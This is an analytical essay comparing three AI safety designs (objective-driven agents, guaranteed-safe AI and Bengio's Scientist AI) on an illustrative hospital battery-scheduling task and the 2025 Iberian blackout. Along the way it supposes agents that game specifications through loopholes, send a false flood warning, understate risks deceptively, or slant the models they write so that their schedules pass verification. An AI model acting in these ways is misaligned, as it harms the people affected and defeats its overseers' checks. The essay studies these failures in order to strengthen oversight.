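All three versions would allow a schedule that cuts off a street of homes to keep the hospital running. That might be the right choice, but nobody has yet decided that it is. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority. The town could put the hospital's supply first, the supply to homes second and cheap electricity third. A strict ranking would let even a tiny improvement for the hospital justify cutting power to any number of homes. Their requirement that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely helps prevent this. Once the hospital's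 supply reaches 0.9999, the system has no reason to improve it further and can turn to the homes.

### Compared with doing nothing

Suppose a storm creates a 5% chance of a blackout at the hospital, whatever the batteries do. The formula above would reject every schedule, including the best one. Two of the designs can avoid this by judging a system on the risk it adds. Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual", meaning what would happen if the system did not act. One way to write it is

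P(H | schedule) − P(H | nothing) ≤ δ.

In the storm, both probabilities are 5%, so the difference is zero and the schedule passes. The Scientist AI's guardrail similarly compares releasing an answer with abstaining, but it uses log-odds.

This baseline works badly when inaction is itself dangerous. Suppose the batteries are nearly flat, and the chance of a blackout is 40% unless someone recharges them before the storm. One schedule recharges them a little, earns £500 from trading and leaves a 30% chance of a blackout. Another earns nothing and leaves a 1% chance. Both pass because they are safer than doing nothing, and a system seeking income will choose the first. Doing nothing also passes, since it adds no risk over the baseline. The test can only block schedules, so it can't require the one that would protect the hospital.

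A narrow H can make things worse by leaving out other harms. If H is a fire in the battery building, recharging slightly raises the probability of H. The guardrail might then withhold the recharging schedule, and the hospital would lose power in the storm.

The baseline can also get worse as the town comes to depend on the AI, which makes the test easier to pass. In the first year, the town's engineers might step in whenever the AI gives no schedule, and keep the risk of a blackout at 0.1%. If the town later dismisses them, nobody will step in, and the risk without a schedule might be 20%. A schedule with a 5% risk would have failed the test in the first year but would now pass.

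Somebody therefore has to define "nothing", which could mean leaving the batteries idle, repeating yesterday's schedule or calling an engineer. Bengio and colleagues say that an agent would need a conservative default action or policy to fall back on. The backup controller in guaranteed-safe AI could serve as this fallback, and would be a better baseline than inaction. If it keeps the risk at 0.02%, the town can reject any schedule that is noticeably riskier. The town would still need an absolute limit on risk, in case the backup is also poor.

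An objective-driven agent has no such baseline. In the earlier planning example, the agent scored holding the batteries steady by the same costs as any other action. A blackout caused by doing nothing therefore scores as badly as one caused by a bad trade. But the agent also lacks a bias towards leaving things alone, which would be useful when its world model is unreliable.

### Gaps and the search for them

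The cost and the formula share a flaw, which is that supply always meets demand in an evacuated hospital because demand is zero. A scheduler that controls only battery switches can't evacuate a hospital, but an agent that can also send messages might find it easier to send a false flood warning than to keep a reserve. The sentence for H handles this better, since most people would still say that an evacuated hospital without electricity had lost power. But if the power stayed on, the false warning would not count as H either.

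Such gaps might never matter under ordinary conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Supply meets demand" is a good sign that patients are safe, as long as no system is searching for other ways to make it true. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning.

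The planner in LeCun's design searches directly for low costs, so it will tend to find any gap that its world model can represent. A verifier doesn't search this way, but it accepts every behaviour the specification permits. The AI that proposes schedules is usually optimising something else, such as income, and will use whatever freedom the specification leaves. Even if the system can satisfy the specification completely, the AI can still choose the cheapest acceptable schedule, which may only just meet the 0.9999 requirement and shift every shortage onto homes.

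Bengio and colleagues concede that an H able to withstand this kind of pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to act as people intend. They think an imperfect H is good enough for their purpose because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. Training never rewards the Predictor for avoiding H or bringing it about, so it creates no incentive to exploit loopholes in H.

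This argument is good as long as nothing else is searching for loopholes. Suppose a scaffold generates 1,000 schedules and keeps the most profitable one that the guardrail allows, and that 0.5% of possible schedules save money by leaving a nursing home without power. If the schedules are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 1,000 does this, and if such schedules are also the most profitable, the scaffold will choose one. The Predictor could be exactly right about the hospital and still not block that schedule, because H doesn't mention the nursing home. The claim therefore holds for hidden goals in the Predictor, which the theorem is about, but not for a Predictor that guards an agent, because the agent's optimisation can exploit what H leaves out.

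Designers could try to close the gaps with a broader H, such as "someone in the town comes to serious harm this year", but this can make the guardrail less sensitive. The guardrail measures the change in the log-odds of H, which depends on how likely H already is. For example, an answer might add 0.1 percentage points to the probability of harm, with the guardrail's threshold set at 0.01. If H is a blackout at the hospital, with a background probability of 0.01%, the log-odds rise by 2.4 and the guardrail blocks the answer. If H is the broad event, with a background probability of 50%, the log-odds rise by only 0.004, and the guardrail releases the answer despite its one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously harming someone.

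Several narrow events, each with its own test, would work better, though the list could still be incomplete. The theorem would then give a bound for each event, and the chance that the Predictor is dangerous for at least one of them could be as high as the sum of those bounds.

### Whose preferences count?

One alternative to writing everything down is to infer people's preferences from their behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most sources of data can't identify a person's preferences uniquely, even with infinitely many examples. For example, the town's engineers may have always kept 2 MWh in reserve, either to protect the hospital or to avoid deep discharges, which wear out the batteries. The records would be the same either way. But if the town bought batteries that didn't wear out, the reserve would still be needed only if it was meant to protect the hospital.

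They suggest that AI could help by looking for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For example, it could show hospital staff a schedule with a five-second interruption and ask whether they would accept it. Ammann wants similar tools to expose hidden assumptions and draw out knowledge that is hard to state or spread across several groups. She expects this work to become more important as AI takes over the proofs, because people will then have to place most of their trust in the specification and the assumptions around it.

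People other than hospital staff are also affected. By definition, guaranteed-safe AI needs a specification that encodes society's criteria for risk. Dalrymple and colleagues say these criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. They could include a limit on how often harms of each size may occur. For example, the town might accept a power cut to a hundred homes once a year, but a power cut to the hospital only once in a thousand years.

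ARIA's programme includes research on how to reach such decisions. Ammann wants diverse groups to be able to deliberate over acceptable risks, and wants quantitative bargaining methods that can combine their preferences even when those preferences are only partly known. The best-known method of this kind, from the mathematician John Nash, chooses the option with the largest product of the parties' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. With invented scores for different sizes of the hospital's reserve, this method can choose a different option from the one with the largest total gain.

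| Reserve | Hospital's gain | Residents' gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Medium | 6 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| Small | 2 | 7 | 9 | 14 |

Adding favours the large reserve, while Nash's method favours the medium one. If the hospital then finds a backup supplier in case the talks fail, its gain from every option falls by 5. It would now refuse the small reserve, and the products for the large and medium reserves become 5 and 4, so Nash's method selects the large one. The hospital gets more because it needs the deal less, which residents may reasonably think unfair. The choice of method therefore also needs some kind of legitimacy that mathematics can't provide.

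Ammann sets a high standard for this part of the programme, which is that specifications will be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection" if it succeeds. She presents preference aggregation as an open challenge, so the town does not yet have a ready method to adopt.

In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun expects people to remain the boss of AI systems that are better than they are at solving individual problems, much as a PhD adviser directs a talented student. "We will still tell them what to work on," he says. Neither this nor his proposed guardrail of submission to humans settles which people are in charge. If the mayor tells the agent to sell the reserve and a doctor tells it not to, the designer must already have decided whose instruction counts. In LeCun's design, the people who write the hardwired costs make that decision, subject to whatever approval regulators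 require.

### When the owner chooses badly

None of the three designs stops an owner from choosing a bad objective. The owner of an objective-driven agent could leave out the cost term for homes, or add a term that rewards power cuts in a rival's district. If those terms were immutable, nobody could then correct the objective. A verifier could also prove that a schedule will reliably cut power to that district, and the proof would be as sound as one about the hospital.

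The safety argument of Bengio and colleagues does not cover deliberate misuse, and an owner could misuse even the guardrail. Suppose a power company defines H as "the regulator fines the company". If an engineer asks whether the backup line is faulty, and an honest answer would make a fine more likely, the scaffold would withhold that answer even though the Predictor is still honest.

A written objective at least gives outsiders something to inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that concrete specifications make democratic oversight easier, because regulators and the public can challenge them, as they can in other safety-critical industries. They also think that parties with little trust in each other could use proofs to check compliance, as countries have used inspections under nuclear treaties. Bengio's group similarly requires people to audit the criteria that the Scientist AI's scaffold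 uses. An auditor who read the power company's definition of H would see the problem at once.

That depends on someone having the right to look and the power to object. Ammann lists accountability and the ability to contest decisions among her programme's open questions. Bengio and colleagues give the concentration of economic, computational or political resources in a single actor as one example of a harmful event. That could cover an owner using the system to gain power, but the owner would have little reason to list it as a harm unless someone else could insist.

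## How would each design fail on the same task?

Nobody has run the three designs on the same task, but their developers describe them in enough detail to work out what each would do with the town's battery and where it could go wrong. The town's figures are illustrative.

### An ordinary evening

The task is the three-hour planning problem from earlier, in which the battery starts at 3 MWh and the hourly prices are £200, £300 and £50 per MWh. The hospital draws half a megawatt and engineers can repair its main line within four hours, so it needs a reserve of 2 MWh. The line has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in any hour. In 1% of line failures, the battery doesn't take over, and a battery holding less than 2 MWh can't last until the repair.

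With a full reserve, the risk of a blackout is therefore 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 per hour. In an hour when the battery is short, any line failure causes a blackout, so the risk is 1 in 1,000.

| Schedule | Income | Risk of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold, hold | £0 | 0.003% |
| Hold, sell, hold | £300 | 0.003% |
| Sell, sell, buy | £450 | 0.102% |

To build an objective-driven agent, engineers would train an encoder and a world model on years of meter readings and write a guardrail cost for the reserve. As before, the agent would choose "hold, sell, hold". The operator would see the first action and perhaps the whole plan, with its predicted charges, but no probability of a blackout.

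In the guaranteed-safe AI design, engineers would write the failure rates into a model as upper limits and require a probability of at least 0.9999 that the hospital keeps its power that evening. If an AI proposed "hold, sell, hold", the verifier would add up the three hourly risks and return 0.99997, and the operator would receive the schedule with a certificate. For "sell, sell, buy", it would return 0.99898 and reject the schedule.

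The Scientist AI's operator would propose the schedules. The Predictor would return the last column of the table, possibly with statements that explain it, such as "The main line fails in the second hour." The operator would then choose a schedule. The Predictor wouldn't suggest "hold, sell, hold" if nobody had proposed it. Bengio and colleagues also allow the guardrail to screen actions as well as answers. Compared with holding, "sell, sell, buy" raises the log-odds of a blackout by about 3.5, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would block it.

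### A reading unlike any in the training data

Suppose a software update makes the battery's meter report kilowatt-hours instead of megawatt-hours. The battery holds 1.5 MWh, which is below the reserve, but the meter shows 1,500. Before the update, the meter had never shown more than 6, the battery's capacity in MWh.

Nobody can predict what representation the agent's encoder will produce from 1,500. If it resembles the one for a full battery, the guardrail cost will be zero, and the agent may sell and leave only 0.5 MWh. A filter like Seo and colleagues', which treats disagreement among several predictors as a sign of danger, might stop the sale. But *When World Models Lie* warns that disagreement can stay small even when predictions don't match observations.

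The filter in that paper instead measures the gap between the last predicted state and the state inferred from the new observation, and allows for errors of about that size. This would probably catch the jump from 1.5 MWh to an apparently full battery. But an hour later, the agent would be predicting from the wrong state, and a reading of 500 might also look like a full battery. Prediction and observation would roughly agree again, so the filter would allow for only small errors. The operator would see a healthy reserve until the hospital needed it. A simple limit on the raw reading would work better, but an engineer would have to think to add it.

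In guaranteed-safe AI, the model already contains such a limit, because engineers had to specify how much the battery can hold. A monitor that checks readings against the model, as Ammann proposes, would immediately reject a reading of 1,500, alert the operator and hand control to the backup. A subtler fault could still get through. If the meter froze at 3, every reading would fit the model while the battery was scheduled to hold its charge. The monitor would detect the fault only after a sale that should have lowered the charge.

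The Scientist AI would receive a true record, "The meter showed 1,500 at 18:00." An ideal posterior would favour a change of units, because otherwise the battery would be holding 250 times its capacity. A real Predictor might do worse, since Bengio and colleagues describe the network's direct answers as "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution", meaning unreliable on inputs unlike the training data. The operator could compare the direct answer with one that uses the Explainer's statements. If both were wrong in the same way, the comparison would not reveal the error, and the operator would see an ordinary-looking probability.

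### A hazard missing from the model

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find out why. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that made generators disconnect in a cascade because the voltage was too high. It was the first blackout of this kind in the European power system.

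Grid operators have to control voltage as well as keep supply equal to demand. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering any net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, the voltage rose.

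At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed within about two seconds by 928 MW across several regions. The lost plants had been absorbing some reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:21, Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

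A model of supply and demand would have given little warning. EPRI (2025), an electricity research institute, put demand before the event at about 28 GW, compared with a peak of 45 GW, and found enough reserve to replace two nuclear units, or 2 GW. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that Spain was exporting about 5 GW. The three losses above came to 2.01 GW, roughly what the reserve could cover. A model that assigned each loss a probability of 1 in 1,000 and treated them as independent would put the probability of all three at one in a billion, but each loss made the next more likely.

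Suppose the town was in Spain and its system had to choose a schedule at 12:30 that day, using a model that covered only supply, demand and failures of the hospital's line.

- The objective-driven agent would have planned an ordinary afternoon of trading around the reserve.
- The verifier would have certified any schedule that kept the reserve, at 0.99997.
- The Predictor, if its data and explanations were limited in the same way, would have put the risk at 0.003%.

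The hospital would have lost its grid supply three minutes later. Its reserve would have lasted four hours, but parts of Spain waited up to 16 hours for power to return.

A monitor and a backup wouldn't necessarily have helped. The grid had its own version of both, automatic schemes that cut off customers when frequency falls, which usually means supply is too low. According to Power Magazine, these schemes worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because their designers had planned mainly for shortages of generation. ENTSO-E's timeline puts the fall in frequency at 12:33:19, two seconds before the lines disconnected. More inertia (the rotating mass that slows changes in frequency) wouldn't have kept Spain synchronized with Europe either, according to a passage of the final report quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

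Earlier signs appeared in the voltage. EPRI found large, rapid fluctuations throughout the morning, with voltages rising into the emergency range. A monitor that checked only supply and demand would not have detected them.

The engineers could have added voltage to the model, but they would have had to get several details right. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that same level. The panel also found generators whose protection disconnected them below the voltage they were required to withstand, so a proof that assumed everyone followed the rules would still have relied on a false assumption.

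The specification could also have been wrong. According to a section of the final report reproduced in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. That was too short to meet the official criterion for a voltage violation, which requires more than 30 seconds. If engineers had copied that criterion into a formula, the formula would have counted the overvoltage as acceptable.

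An objective-driven agent that received voltage readings might have learned how output affects voltage. But ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* confirms that no such cascade had led to a blackout in continental Europe's grid before, so the agent would have had no example to learn from. Half an hour before the collapse, operators damped oscillations in the grid by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which raised the voltage. An agent whose objective penalized oscillations but not high voltage might have made the same mistake.

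A Scientist AI without the artificial restriction has the best chance here, because its data can include warnings that nobody has put into a grid model. UKERC reports that Spain's grid operator had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for approval to change the rules. Power Magazine mentions a 2024 incident in southeast Europe with similar causes. The Explainer could have proposed "Spain's voltage control is inadequate", and the Predictor could have raised its estimate.

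Even so, the estimate might have been too low for anyone to act on. One such blackout in 20 years is a daily chance of about 1 in 7,300. If the morning's warning signs had multiplied the odds by 20, the forecast would still have been below 0.3%.

After the blackout, a forecast like that would be hard to judge, since a single event doesn't refute a low probability. Guaranteed-safe AI would be easier to diagnose. The certificate would have failed just as badly, but engineers could read its written assumptions and find that voltage was missing. With an objective-driven agent, they would have to work out what a learned representation had left out.

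### A harm nobody wrote down

The town's definition of harm covers only the hospital. One cold evening, a street's supply line will overload unless the battery powers the street for an hour or the town cuts off the street's power. Using the battery this way means giving up a £300 sale. Two people on the street use ventilators at home.

As with the earlier schedules that cut off homes, none of the designs would block the cut, even though the component that checks for harm works correctly in each. The objective-driven agent would make the cut to save £300, the verifier would accept it, and the Predictor would give the same 0.003% for both options.

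Someone who knew about the ventilators could catch the mistake, and the Scientist AI's operator has one more opportunity to do so when choosing between options. If the Predictor's records include an application for priority supply, it could answer a question about home medical equipment, but someone would have to ask. If engineers added a second harmful event, "a resident who depends on powered medical equipment loses power", the cut might raise that event's probability from 0.2% to 95%. The log-odds would rise by about 9, and the guardrail would block the cut.

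The other designs need an equally small change (a new cost term or another clause in the formula), plus a model that includes the ventilators. A world model trained on meter readings would represent a ventilator only as a small, steady demand for electricity. The engineers would have to ask someone who knows the residents, such as the community nurse, who probably has a list of who uses one.

This failure could go unnoticed for a long time. The operator's screen would show an uninterrupted supply to the hospital, and a death at home might never reach the grid's records. The Iberian blackout may have killed at least eight people, through causes such as candle fires and generator fumes. A definition limited to hospitals wouldn't count those deaths.

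### A learned component with an unintended aim

In the objective-driven agent, an unintended aim could form in the critic, which estimates costs beyond the end of the plan. Suppose that a full battery usually came before a cheap evening in the training data, and the critic learned to assign a low cost to a full battery in itself. The agent would then hoard electricity, buying at £300 when it should sell. An operator could notice the hoarding and trace it to the critic using a log of the separate cost terms. The hardwired guardrail wouldn't prevent the hoarding, because it keeps the hospital's reserve full.

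A bias in the world model would be harder to find. If training had made the model overstate the charge left after profitable sales, both the planner and anyone reviewing its plans would see the same inflated figure. Wang and colleagues point out that a world model provides good evidence about a system's behaviour only if it is sufficiently independent of that system. A separate meter would reveal the error, but only after a sale, which may be too late for the hospital.

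Guaranteed-safe AI handles this fault best. Suppose the AI that proposes schedules favours a rival trader. It could suggest "hold, hold, sell", which stops the town from selling in the £300 hour and earns only £50. The verifier would accept this schedule because it keeps the reserve, as do 21 of the other 26 possible schedules. The town could lose £250 that evening, but the limit on the hospital's risk would be just as valid as with an honest AI. Comparing the proposal with the most profitable acceptable schedule would expose the loss.

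That protection weakens if the same AI also writes the model or the specification. The AI could put the line's failure rate at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the verifier would accept "sell, sell, buy". Only an audit or the line's own records would show the error. Ammann's programme assumes that AI agents can help without people trusting them blindly, but she says that how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

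The Scientist AI could fail if its Predictor understated the danger of "sell, sell, buy", reporting it as 0.003%. The operator would probably choose the schedule because it earns £450, and the guardrail would approve it because it uses the same Predictor. Theorem 5.26 limits how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor, but nobody can yet calculate that limit. If the town used the schedule every evening, the first blackout would come after nearly three years, on average.

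A quicker check uses the law of total probability, which requires an event's probability to equal its average probability across all possible explanations, weighted by how likely each explanation is. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses this law to test current language models on facts they have to infer from evidence. The town's operator could ask how likely the line is to fail in the hour when the battery is short, and how likely a blackout is if it does. Honest answers would be 0.1% and 100%, which imply a blackout risk of at least 0.1% and so contradict a total of 0.003%.

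A deceptive Predictor could stay consistent by also claiming that the line almost never fails. But the line fails about nine times a year, so the town's records would contradict that claim within months. Breaking a rare disaster into more common events makes false answers easier to detect. This works less well for events like the Iberian cascade, where nobody had records of the crucial step. A Predictor that gave consistent but false answers only about such steps would still pass the check.

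### What people have to trust, and what they get

No experiment has compared the three designs, so the two tables below are analysis based on the developers' papers and on evidence about each design's parts.

| Design | Component to trust | Learned? | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-driven agent | Perception | Yes | Compare it with extra sensors |
| | World model | Yes | Compare its predictions with later observations |
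| | Critic | Yes | Compare its estimates with later costs, and test rare disasters separately |
| | Configurator | Yes, in LeCun's plan | Log the weights it sets and enforce minimums |
| | Guardrail cost | No | Read it, and test whether its inputs have kept their meaning |
| | Search procedure | No | Try it on problems with known answers |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | World model | Partly or not at all | Audit its assumptions, measure its errors and monitor it in use |
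| | Specification | Sometimes | Show edge cases to the people it affects |
| | Proof checker | No | Run several independent checkers |
| | Monitor and backup | Preferably not | Prove their properties and hold drills |
| Scientist AI | Contextualisation | Not yet settled | Audit samples of its records |
| | Data and prior | No | Look for gaps and tampering |
| | Predictor | Yes | Compare its answers with records and with one another; search for dangerous versions |
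| | Explainer | Yes | Have the Predictor evaluate its statements, and vary them |
| | Harmful events, thresholds and scaffold | No | Read them, and ask affected people what is missing |

Guaranteed-safe AI is the only one of the three that would give the town's operator a proven figure for the risk of a blackout.

| Design | Under these assumptions (A) | This event (H) | Has a probability of at most (δ) | Exclusions |
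|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-driven agent | The representation keeps what matters, predictions are accurate, the cost penalises every harmful state, and the search finds a good plan | The agent causes a harm that its guardrails cover | No figure yet | Harms without a cost term; actions by the fast policy; effects that neither the plan nor the critic foresees |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | The model includes what the world can do, the starting measurements are right, the checker is sound, and the proof is about the system in use | The system violates its specification | The proven limit, such as 0.003% per evening | Harms outside the specification; hazards outside the model; anything after the period it covers |
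| Scientist AI | Dangerous Predictors make up at most R_shell of any loss band before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad | Training produces a dangerous Predictor | C_bad × R_shell, with no numerical value yet | Misuse; honest mistakes; hazards the data don't reveal; agents built on the Predictor; several Predictors interacting |

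## Can the three designs be combined?

An objective-driven agent can find a battery schedule but gives no figure for its risk. A natural solution is to have the Scientist AI's Predictor, which can't propose schedules itself, estimate that risk. Bengio's group worked out a way to check an agent's plans in this way before it proposed the Scientist AI.

### A Bayesian guard over an agent

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an upper limit on the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well, one of whom is right. Averaging the forecasts can hide that expert's warning. The true risk can't be higher than the most alarming forecast, so the committee can use that forecast as its limit. Real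 theories differ in plausibility, so the guard they propose ignores those with a very low posterior probability.

Suppose the town's records leave three theories about the hospital's supply, and the agent wants to run a particular schedule.

| Theory | Posterior | Risk of a blackout under the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The main line is sound | 70% | 0.1% |
| The main line is worn | 25% | 1% |
| The main line and the backup share a damaged joint | 5% | 20% |

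The average risk is about 1.3%. A guard that compared this average with a 5% limit would approve the schedule, even though the risk is 20% if the last theory is true.

The 2024 guard instead ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction β of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk among the theories it keeps.

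| β | Theories kept | Risk the guard uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Sound | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | Sound, worn | 1% |
| 0.004 | All three | 20% |

The theorem gives a threshold for β. Let π be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the chance of failure that the town accepts. If β is less than δπ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guard never drops the true theory, so its figure is never below the true risk. If π is 10% and δ is 5%, β has to be below 0.005.

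The proof resembles the one for the certificate 2ˣ. It uses the quantity 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. This quantity starts at 10 and does not rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 10/200, or 5%. The true theory's posterior therefore stays above 0.5% with probability at least 95%, and any theory above 0.5% passes the cutoff.

This argument allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, which matters because the agent's own schedules affect what the meters show next. If the observations were independent draws from fixed conditions, the posterior would converge on the true theory, and the guard could eventually use a simpler rule. It would multiply each theory's posterior by its risk, find the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's risk. In the example, this again gives 20%. But the theorem guarantees the simpler rule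 only after an unspecified amount of data. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for dependent data, which divides the largest product by δπ. Here that gives 0.01/0.005, or 200%, which is useless as a limit.

The guards were tested on an "exploding bandit", a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depends on ten features, each of which may or may not contribute to it, so there are 1,024 theories about which ones do. The agent has up to 25 turns and tends to choose the arms it expects to give the highest rewards. If any single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous.

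Over 10,000 episodes, the guard refused almost every arm when β was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When β was close to 1, it rarely refused, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guard that averaged over the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. Even a guard that knew the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion if it allowed a 10% risk on each turn, because the chance of at least one explosion over 25 such turns is about 93%.

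The guarantee applies only at the cautious end of this range. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, β must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At larger values, the guard's risk estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the guaranteed rate, but mainly for the safer arms. When β was large and an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, the guard usually underestimated the danger. The experiment therefore supports the mathematics but doesn't show that the guarantee is practical, even in a world small enough to calculate every posterior exactly.

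The guard also needs the true theory to be on its list. If nobody has thought of a shared joint, no value of β will add it to the list. With independent data, the posterior then concentrates on whichever listed theories best predict the observations, and those theories may still be badly wrong about blackouts.

One result helps a guard block tampering. While the hospital's meter works, the theories "the hospital loses power" and "the meter records a loss of power" fit the data equally well, so a sufficiently cautious guard keeps both. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the meter if tampering counts as a harm under the theory about real power cuts. If that attempt succeeds, the data will favour the theory about the recording, because they come from the meter, and the guard may not be able to block later attempts.

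Bengio's group has since changed the guard's design. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues required the guard to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI can't easily get round it. The release rule in their 2026 paper uses the Predictor's overall probability of harm, not the highest risk among plausible theories. The overall probability is much easier to compute, since finding the right set of theories is considerably harder than approximating the posterior, according to the 2024 paper. But in the example above, the rule would start from 1.3%, not 20%, so designers would need a stricter threshold to compensate.

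The 2026 paper also added an argument about how the Predictor acquires its errors. The 2024 bounds take the posterior as given and leave open how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in a neural network's estimate of it. Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep the Predictor from developing its own goals, but it doesn't stop the agent from searching for those loopholes.

### A bound over many world models

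Guaranteed-safe AI could also use a set of weighted theories instead of a single world model. Bengio and colleagues fit their 2024 method into the guaranteed-safe framework. The posterior over theories is the world model, the harmful event is the specification, and the verifier compares the risk bound with an accepted limit.

In the supply line example, the proven risk of a blackout depended on how likely the overload was to rise each minute. A Predictor could assign a posterior probability to each of the three values that the engineers considered.

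| Chance of a rise each minute | Proven limit on the risk | Posterior | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| 0.4 | 0.9% | 9% | 0.08% |
| 1/2 | 10% | 1% | 0.10% |

The total is 0.27%, above the 0.2% that the town's specification allows. The controller would have passed if the proof had covered only the most probable model. The combined bound is more transparent because it includes the engineers' doubt about their model instead of leaving it as an unstated assumption.

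However, the town can no longer check the whole figure with a small, trusted program. The three certificates are still ordinary proofs, but the posteriors are the output of a trained network. A small error in the probability of an unlikely theory could change the decision. For example, if the Predictor gave the last theory 0.1% instead of 1% and added the difference to the first, the total would fall to 0.18% and the controller would pass.

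A simple program could check some of this. If two theories are written as formulas, the ratio of their posteriors depends only on their priors and on how well each predicts the records. The program could recalculate that ratio and detect whether the Predictor had understated the last theory's probability. It couldn't supply a missing theory or check the priors.

A related method, safe policy improvement, avoids weighting the theories. As *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes it, the method keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is certifiably better than the old one under all of them. This works when engineers can list every state in a table and have a lot of data, but it does not scale to general problems. And because the new policy is compared only with the old one, a town that started with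 a dangerous scheduler might end up with one that is only slightly less dangerous.

### Checking a world model that the agent has learned

Combining LeCun's design with guaranteed-safe AI is difficult for a more basic reason, which is that a verifier can't examine every state of a continuous learned representation. One answer is to group the states into a finite abstraction, which for the battery might be a few hundred combinations of charge, demand and weather. A model checker, a program that works through every state and transition of a finite model, can then calculate the probability of a blackout exactly.

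To transfer that result to the real battery, engineers need to know how much error the grouping introduces. Bisimulation metrics measure this by comparing two states' rewards and how likely the states are to lead to the same results. If two states in a group behave almost identically, treating them as one adds little error. The 2026 proposal cites work that applies such metrics to learned representations, so that engineers can approximately verify a neural policy on a compressed model.

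It suggests that the agent keep measuring abstraction error as it learns. Suppose a warehouse robot has trained mostly in the main corridor, then finds a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the robot has never encountered one. If the shortcut made up one step in 10,000 of the training data, the model could be completely wrong there and still have an average error of 0.01%. That average would no longer reflect the model's accuracy once the robot took the shortcut on every trip. Under the proposal, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified and either send the robot to collect more data or keep it away. Current estimates of abstraction error are often less useful because they assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has already explored everywhere.

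Under the proposal, a language model would handle unfamiliar surroundings by writing a small world model as a program in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. A model checker would test the program and return counterexamples. The agent would act, observe the results and request a revision. People can read the program and see what it leaves out, which is an important advantage over checking a neural network.

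Two parts of the scheme could weaken its guarantees. When a corridor is blocked, the language model revises the robot's specification as well as its world model, so a proof might succeed because the requirement became easier to meet. The proposal would also use the verifier's verdicts as a reward for training the language model. Unless the reward also depends on predicting new observations correctly, training could favour world models that leave out forklifts, because a warehouse without them is easier to verify.

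Today's methods can either handle large systems or give strong guarantees, but not both. The safety filters of Seo and colleagues can handle camera images but offer no overall guarantee, while the certificate method that divides the state space into cells offers one, but only in two dimensions so far. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* reports that methods that verify an agent during training are similarly limited, because they either need an accurate model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment, need fully known dynamics, or do not scale.

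### A planner on top of a Scientist AI

The Predictor becomes part of an agent as soon as someone writes code that generates schedules and picks the one with the lowest predicted harm:

a* = argmin Q(H | do(a)), taken over all candidate schedules a.

This is the planning rule of an objective-driven agent, with the Predictor as both world model and cost. The safest schedule will often be to leave the batteries alone, so the town would probably ask for the highest income subject to a limit on predicted harm. That gives the planner a reason to get as close to the limit as it can.

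Either version tends to find the Predictor's errors, as the planners in the Wall experiments found errors in their world models. An engineer who thinks of three schedules is unlikely to include one that is profitable, dangerous and wrongly rated as safe, but a planner that samples 100,000 may well find one and choose it for its income. This can happen even if neither the planner nor the Predictor has a hidden goal.

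Bengio and colleagues place agents like this outside the scope of their 2026 theorem. The reason is that their argument for dangerous Predictors being rare assumes that H requires many mistakes that fit together, and that nothing in training would arrange them. A planner can arrange them itself by building a schedule from steps that the Predictor happens to misjudge. Scattered errors that are harmless when engineers ask the questions could then be enough for H.

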